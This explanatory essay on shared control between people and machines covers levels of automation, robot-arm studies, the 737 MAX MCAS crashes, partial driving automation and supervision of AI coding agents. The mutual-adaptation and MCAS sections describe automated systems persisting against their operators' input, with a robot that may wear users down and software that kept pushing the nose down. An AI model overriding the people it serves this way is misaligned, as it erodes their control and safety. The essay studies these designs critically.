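Researchers have often described authority as a position on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank proposed an early ten-level scale in 1978, which later researchers reworded. In the version reproduced in MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests one option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 up, the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it decides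 to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

A shared-control arm fits this scale badly because it acts at the same time as the person. Level 6 is probably the closest match, with the person able to veto the action only until the gripper reaches the bottle.

Alonso and de la Puente associate high autonomy with low observability and predictability. Operators who do nearly everything themselves know how the work is going, though they have more to keep track of. This association often holds in practice, but it is partly true by definition, because autonomy levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much information the computer gives the operator.

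When a system blends the operator's commands with the robot's, operators can understand the robot better yet have less control over it. Giving the robot's commands more weight turns the arm further towards the robot's goal, which makes that goal easier to see but harder to change.

*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) applies the automation conundrum to added autonomy as well as to greater reliability. Endsley's slides for *Situation awareness and the future of automation* give three reasons why people lose awareness: they monitor less as their trust grows, the automation changes the feedback they receive, and they process information passively. A display can restore missing feedback, but it does much less about passivity, because the operator is still reading that the arm is turning left rather than turning it.

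The main statistical support for the conundrum is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better while it worked but worse when it failed and they had to take over. Their situation awareness also declined. The harm was most likely once the automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action. Framing the bottle on a screen would therefore be safer than moving the arm towards the bottle, which goes beyond helping with analysis.

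Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that these results apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 studies included participants who weren't students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear operators, automating more of the procedures improved situation awareness.

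The objection is stronger against the claim about awareness than the one about control. Only one of the four studies measured how well people took over the main task by hand. It found no effect, but one study is too little evidence to reassure anyone designing for failures.

### The dispute about levels

The objection was part of a wider exchange in 2018, when David Kaber reopened the question of whether levels of automation are useful. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he discussed, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber still wanted to refine the levels because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. In their replies, Endsley reviewed the benefits of the levels, and Christopher Miller described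 the levels as an attempt to reduce something with many dimensions to fewer.

Jamieson and Skraaning argued that researchers should at least consider dropping the idea of levels of automation. They cited a US aviation report on airlines that had based policies on fixed levels. Pilots could select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, so the combinations didn't fall into a single order from least to most automated, and several airlines gave the levels up. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes.

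On shared autonomy, the critics have the better case. Suppose two arms both give the robot a share of 0.6 while the operator steers, but when the operator releases the joystick, one stops and the other takes full control. The two arms give the operator very different powers. To know whether the operator can prevent a spill, a designer has to find out who chooses the goal, who can stop the arm and how long stopping takes, and can't learn any of this from the share.

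The evidence for the conundrum doesn't depend on the scale, though. People may lose skill and attention as machines take over more work, even if nobody can rank the machines in a single order.

### Feeling in control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing events the sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) measured it while 24 people used a joystick to bring a robot arm to a small can. The joystick set the arm's speed, and the robot's share of control affected only the arm's direction. Participants used shares from 0 to 1 without being told which, and rated statements such as one that the arm had moved as if obeying their will.

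Participants rated their feeling of control lower as the robot's share of control rose. The researchers had given the robot the correct goal, so a machine can reduce people's feeling of control without making a mistake. Participants could usually tell two shares apart when they differed by 0.2, but not when they differed by 0.1.

According to one theory, the feeling of control comes from comparing what people expect an action to do with what happens. Collier and her colleagues therefore suggest estimating part of that feeling from the angle between the direction the operator pushes and the direction the arm moves, which software can calculate during a reach.

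If the suggestion is right, legible motion has a drawback, because the bend that reveals the robot's prediction also increases the mismatch with the operator's push. Participants in the experiments by Liu and colleagues rated the arm's collaboration higher when its motion was legible, so people may tolerate a mismatch they can interpret. Neither team tested this directly.

Participants in Collier's study also reported more agency on trials in which the arm took a longer path, with a correlation of 0.52. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off between agency and efficiency than it appears, because the robot's share of control varied between trials, and a small share both lengthened the path and raised the ratings. On some trials in which the robot had a large share, the path was close to the shortest possible and participants still rated their agency above neutral.

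In a second part, participants could set the robot's share themselves with a dial, and a monitor showed the current value. They never touched the dial during the reach in two-thirds of the 192 trials, and they made a noticeable change in only 15.6 per cent. The average share was at or near 0.5, where the dial started, in 54 per cent of trials. Some people presumably liked that setting. The researchers think others found the dial too much to manage while steering. If so, those participants couldn't use the control the dial gave them.

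People can also exercise control before the robot moves. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people about household robots and found that involving a third party in programming or operating the robot lowered the sense of agency more than letting the robot act autonomously. Respondents felt more agency when they could program the robot themselves, and they cared more about keeping that agency when the task seemed riskier. For an arm used at meals, choosing beforehand which objects it may reach for might matter more than being able to adjust a dial during the meal.

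### Faster, but not always preferred

People want more from a robotic arm than a feeling of control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani et al., 2017) compares ordinary blending, which waits until the robot is confident about the goal, with a stronger method that helps from the start. If a cup and a bottle are both ahead of the arm, the stronger method moves the arm forward before the robot has identified which one the person wants.

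Ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects using both blending and the stronger method. They were faster with the stronger method and used the joystick less, but felt less in control. One participant acknowledged being faster but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." The average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the stronger method), although with so few people this was not significantly different from no preference.

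Another participant came to slightly prefer the stronger method after learning how it behaved. The researchers thought that more practice or an explanation might have changed more participants' preferences, but they did not test this. Some people who preferred blending had spent the trials pushing against the robot, and an explanation wouldn't necessarily have made them want to move the way it did.

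The preference changed with a harder task. In a second experiment, 23 people without disabilities tried to spear a chosen bite of food with a fork held by the robot. They could steer alone, use either kind of shared control, or leave everything to the robot. Each increase in autonomy reduced their feeling of control. Yet they ranked the stronger method above blending, which had given no help for most of each trial because the robot's estimate of the goal was too uncertain. The hard part, turning the fork to point down, came at the beginning, when blending was least likely to help.

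People will apparently give up some control for help with a difficult task, but giving up the choice of food was less popular. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but the robot chose the bite, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. On average, people ranked steering the robot without help above full autonomy, though the difference was not statistically significant.

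The stronger method also had a fault that no display could fix, because the user already had better information than the robot. When the camera slightly misjudged the position of the food, the user could see that the fork was off target and try to correct it, but the robot kept moving the fork back. The researchers suggest that the robot detect such corrections and reduce its help.

### A robot that gives way

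The table-clearing robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* decides when to give way by estimating how adaptable its user is. In its model, a user with an adaptability of 0 never switches to the robot's goal, while one with an adaptability of 0.75 has a 75 per cent chance of switching at the next step, provided they can tell what that goal is.

The robot starts with probabilities for five possible values of the user's adaptability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Suppose these probabilities are equal, so its average estimate is 0.5. The robot moves towards the right-hand bottle, and the user clearly keeps steering left. A user with an adaptability of 0 would always refuse in this way, a user at 0.75 would refuse 25 per cent of the time, and a user at 1 would never refuse. The robot's average estimate therefore falls to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17.

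The robot then compares the gain from the better goal with the penalty for disagreeing with the person. In the experiment, reaching the better bottle earned 11 points and reaching the other earned 10, while each step of open disagreement subtracted 0.32. If we ignore the model's discount for later rewards, the extra point outweighs three such steps but not four. Someone with an adaptability of 0.5 would switch after two steps on average, so the robot should keep going for the better bottle. Someone with an adaptability of 0.25 would take four, so the robot should go along with their choice.

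The researchers tested this with 51 people in three groups. Participants chose which of two bottles to clear first, and the researchers then set the other as the robot's better goal. When the robot adapted to the user, nine of 16 people went for the robot's bottle in the final trial. When it followed the user, only two of 17 changed goals at any point. A third robot, which always went for its own bottle, scored best on the task, but people trusted it less than the adaptive one. Trust in the adaptive robot was not significantly lower than trust in the one that followed the user.

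The comparison with the stubborn robot is flawed because the researchers warned the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but don't report warning the third. Some of the difference in trust may therefore have come from the warning rather than from the robot yielding.

Users can influence this robot, but only by persisting. The robot makes every movement itself and uses joystick input as evidence of what the user wants. It could mistake a user who tires easily and stops resisting for one who is willing to adapt. The robot can also yield too late. In simulations, some completely stubborn users still ended up at the robot's goal because the arm was already close to it when the robot inferred that they wouldn't switch.

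The method makes sense when the robot has information about the task that the user lacks, for instance that one bottle is too heavy to lift first. If the user simply wants the cup, the robot has no better goal to suggest, so there is little reason to use the method.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals. This software could push the plane's nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which pilots can also adjust with switches on the control wheel.

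According to the Indonesian investigators' 2019 final report, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018. The captain countered it more than twenty times with the trim switches, but each time MCAS could start again five seconds after he released them. Pulling back on the control column didn't stop MCAS, although on earlier 737s it interrupts nose-down movement of the stabiliser.

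Telling the pilots about MCAS would surely have improved their chances, but two other flights suggest that disclosure was neither strictly necessary nor enough. The evening before the crash, a different crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. They knew no more about MCAS, but with a third pilot in the cockpit, they used the cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely.

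By the time of the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about the MCAS software and which switches would stop it. The Ethiopian investigators found that the crew used them. With the electric power off, the crew had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made this extremely hard. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US National Transportation Safety Board argued that the final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including leaving the engines at take-off thrust, which kept the speed high. On either account, the crew knew how to stop the software but could not regain control of the aircraft.

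Even a pilot who knew about MCAS had little time to respond to it. US congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed about four. A single activation could last roughly nine seconds, so it could end before a pilot that slow responded.

Boeing's redesign added training and also limited the software's authority. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The last change is the most useful for shared control in general, because it protects a crew that hasn't yet worked out what is happening.

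### Partial driving automation

A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed earlier findings on how this affects drivers. Some studies found that workload moved away from a healthy level, and others found it similar to that of manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

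Crash investigations show what happens when supervision fails, but not how often it succeeds. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sorted 467 crashes into three groups in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which closed in 2024. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to, and the driver could brake but didn't do so in time. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel. These drivers had full control of the steering without realising it.

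Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In a 2018 test-track experiment, Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that drove itself very reliably until it failed to avoid an object ahead. The researchers had explained the system's limits to some of the drivers, and used reminders to keep drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 28 per cent crashed while looking at the object. The researchers concluded that these drivers had expected the car to avoid it.

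Relying on transparency alone is risky because a driver can know that the car sometimes fails to detect obstacles, and see an obstacle ahead, yet not conclude that the car will fail to detect this one. A warning about that particular obstacle would help, but the car can give one only if it has detected the problem.

### Guidance through the steering wheel

Some engineers prefer to keep the driver steering all the time. In haptic shared control, a motor gently turns the steering wheel towards the system's target angle, and the driver can follow the pull or resist it. Abbink, Mulder and Boer argued in their 2012 guidelines for such designs that drivers should always remain in control and receive continuous feedback about the automation.

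The motor can behave like a spring:

torque = stiffness × (the system's angle − the wheel's actual angle)

Suppose the stiffness is 0.3 newton-metres per degree and the system's target steering angle is 5 degrees to the right. A driver who holds the wheel straight feels a pull of 1.5 newton-metres. A driver who steers 5 degrees to the left has to resist 3 newton-metres, or about 16 newtons at the rim of a wheel 38 centimetres across. That is about the weight of a 1.6-kilogram bag, which most drivers could manage for a while.

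In blending, software combines the operator's and the system's commands out of sight, so a joystick can point left while the arm moves right. When a driver and an automated system both turn a steering wheel with an ordinary mechanical column, the car's wheels follow the steering wheel. The car goes where the driver steers unless the system overpowers them, which they feel in their hands at once.

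The stiffness determines whether the driver or the system usually prevails when they steer in different directions. At 3 newton-metres per degree, the driver in the example would clearly feel which way the system was steering, but would need 160 newtons of force to steer left. A low stiffness leaves the driver in charge but gives less help to someone who has drifted out of the lane. Designers can raise the stiffness in an emergency, but the system must then identify emergencies correctly.

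Drivers also keep practising, which addresses Endsley's concern about passivity better than a dashboard message would. They can take over gradually by pulling harder, so the steering does not switch off all at once as it did in the Tesla crashes. But a driver who rests their hands on the wheel and lets it move is hardly more engaged than a passenger. Drivers also cannot tell from the pull why the system is steering. It may have detected an obstacle or mistaken a repair line in the tarmac for a lane marking.

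Scales of automation tend to overlook designs in which a person and a machine control something together. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the standard levels for automated cars, published by the engineering association SAE, exclude lane-keeping assistance, although it is one of the few forms of automation in which the driver and the machine steer at the same time.

### Supervising software agents

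People now face a similar choice with AI agents that write code and run commands. A user can approve each action in advance, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic analysed how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code.

New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.) Anthropic interprets these figures as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in.

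That is plausible, and it suggests that users can give fewer approvals without paying less attention. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and Anthropic was studying its own product. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. Even if exactly 9 per cent of turns needed stopping, users who interrupted 9 per cent could have caught all of them or none.

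Letting the agent run resembles sharing control of an arm in that doing nothing counts as consent, but the tasks are otherwise quite different. A programmer can stop the agent, read what it did and often undo it, while the user of an arm can't undo a spill. The agent also doesn't combine its keystrokes with the user's, so it is always clear who typed what. The task is closest to supervising a machine, and the results provide little evidence about correcting an arm within 2.5 seconds.

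One finding might still be useful for robots. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it. An arm that couldn't tell the cup from the bottle could also pause to ask, which would give the operator time as well as information. The designer would have to use such pauses sparingly, since Javdani and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people get frustrated when a machine keeps asking them questions. The robot can also pause only when it detects its own uncertainty. In the example at the start, the bottle's probability was 0.82, so a robot set to ask only below 0.6 would have carried on.
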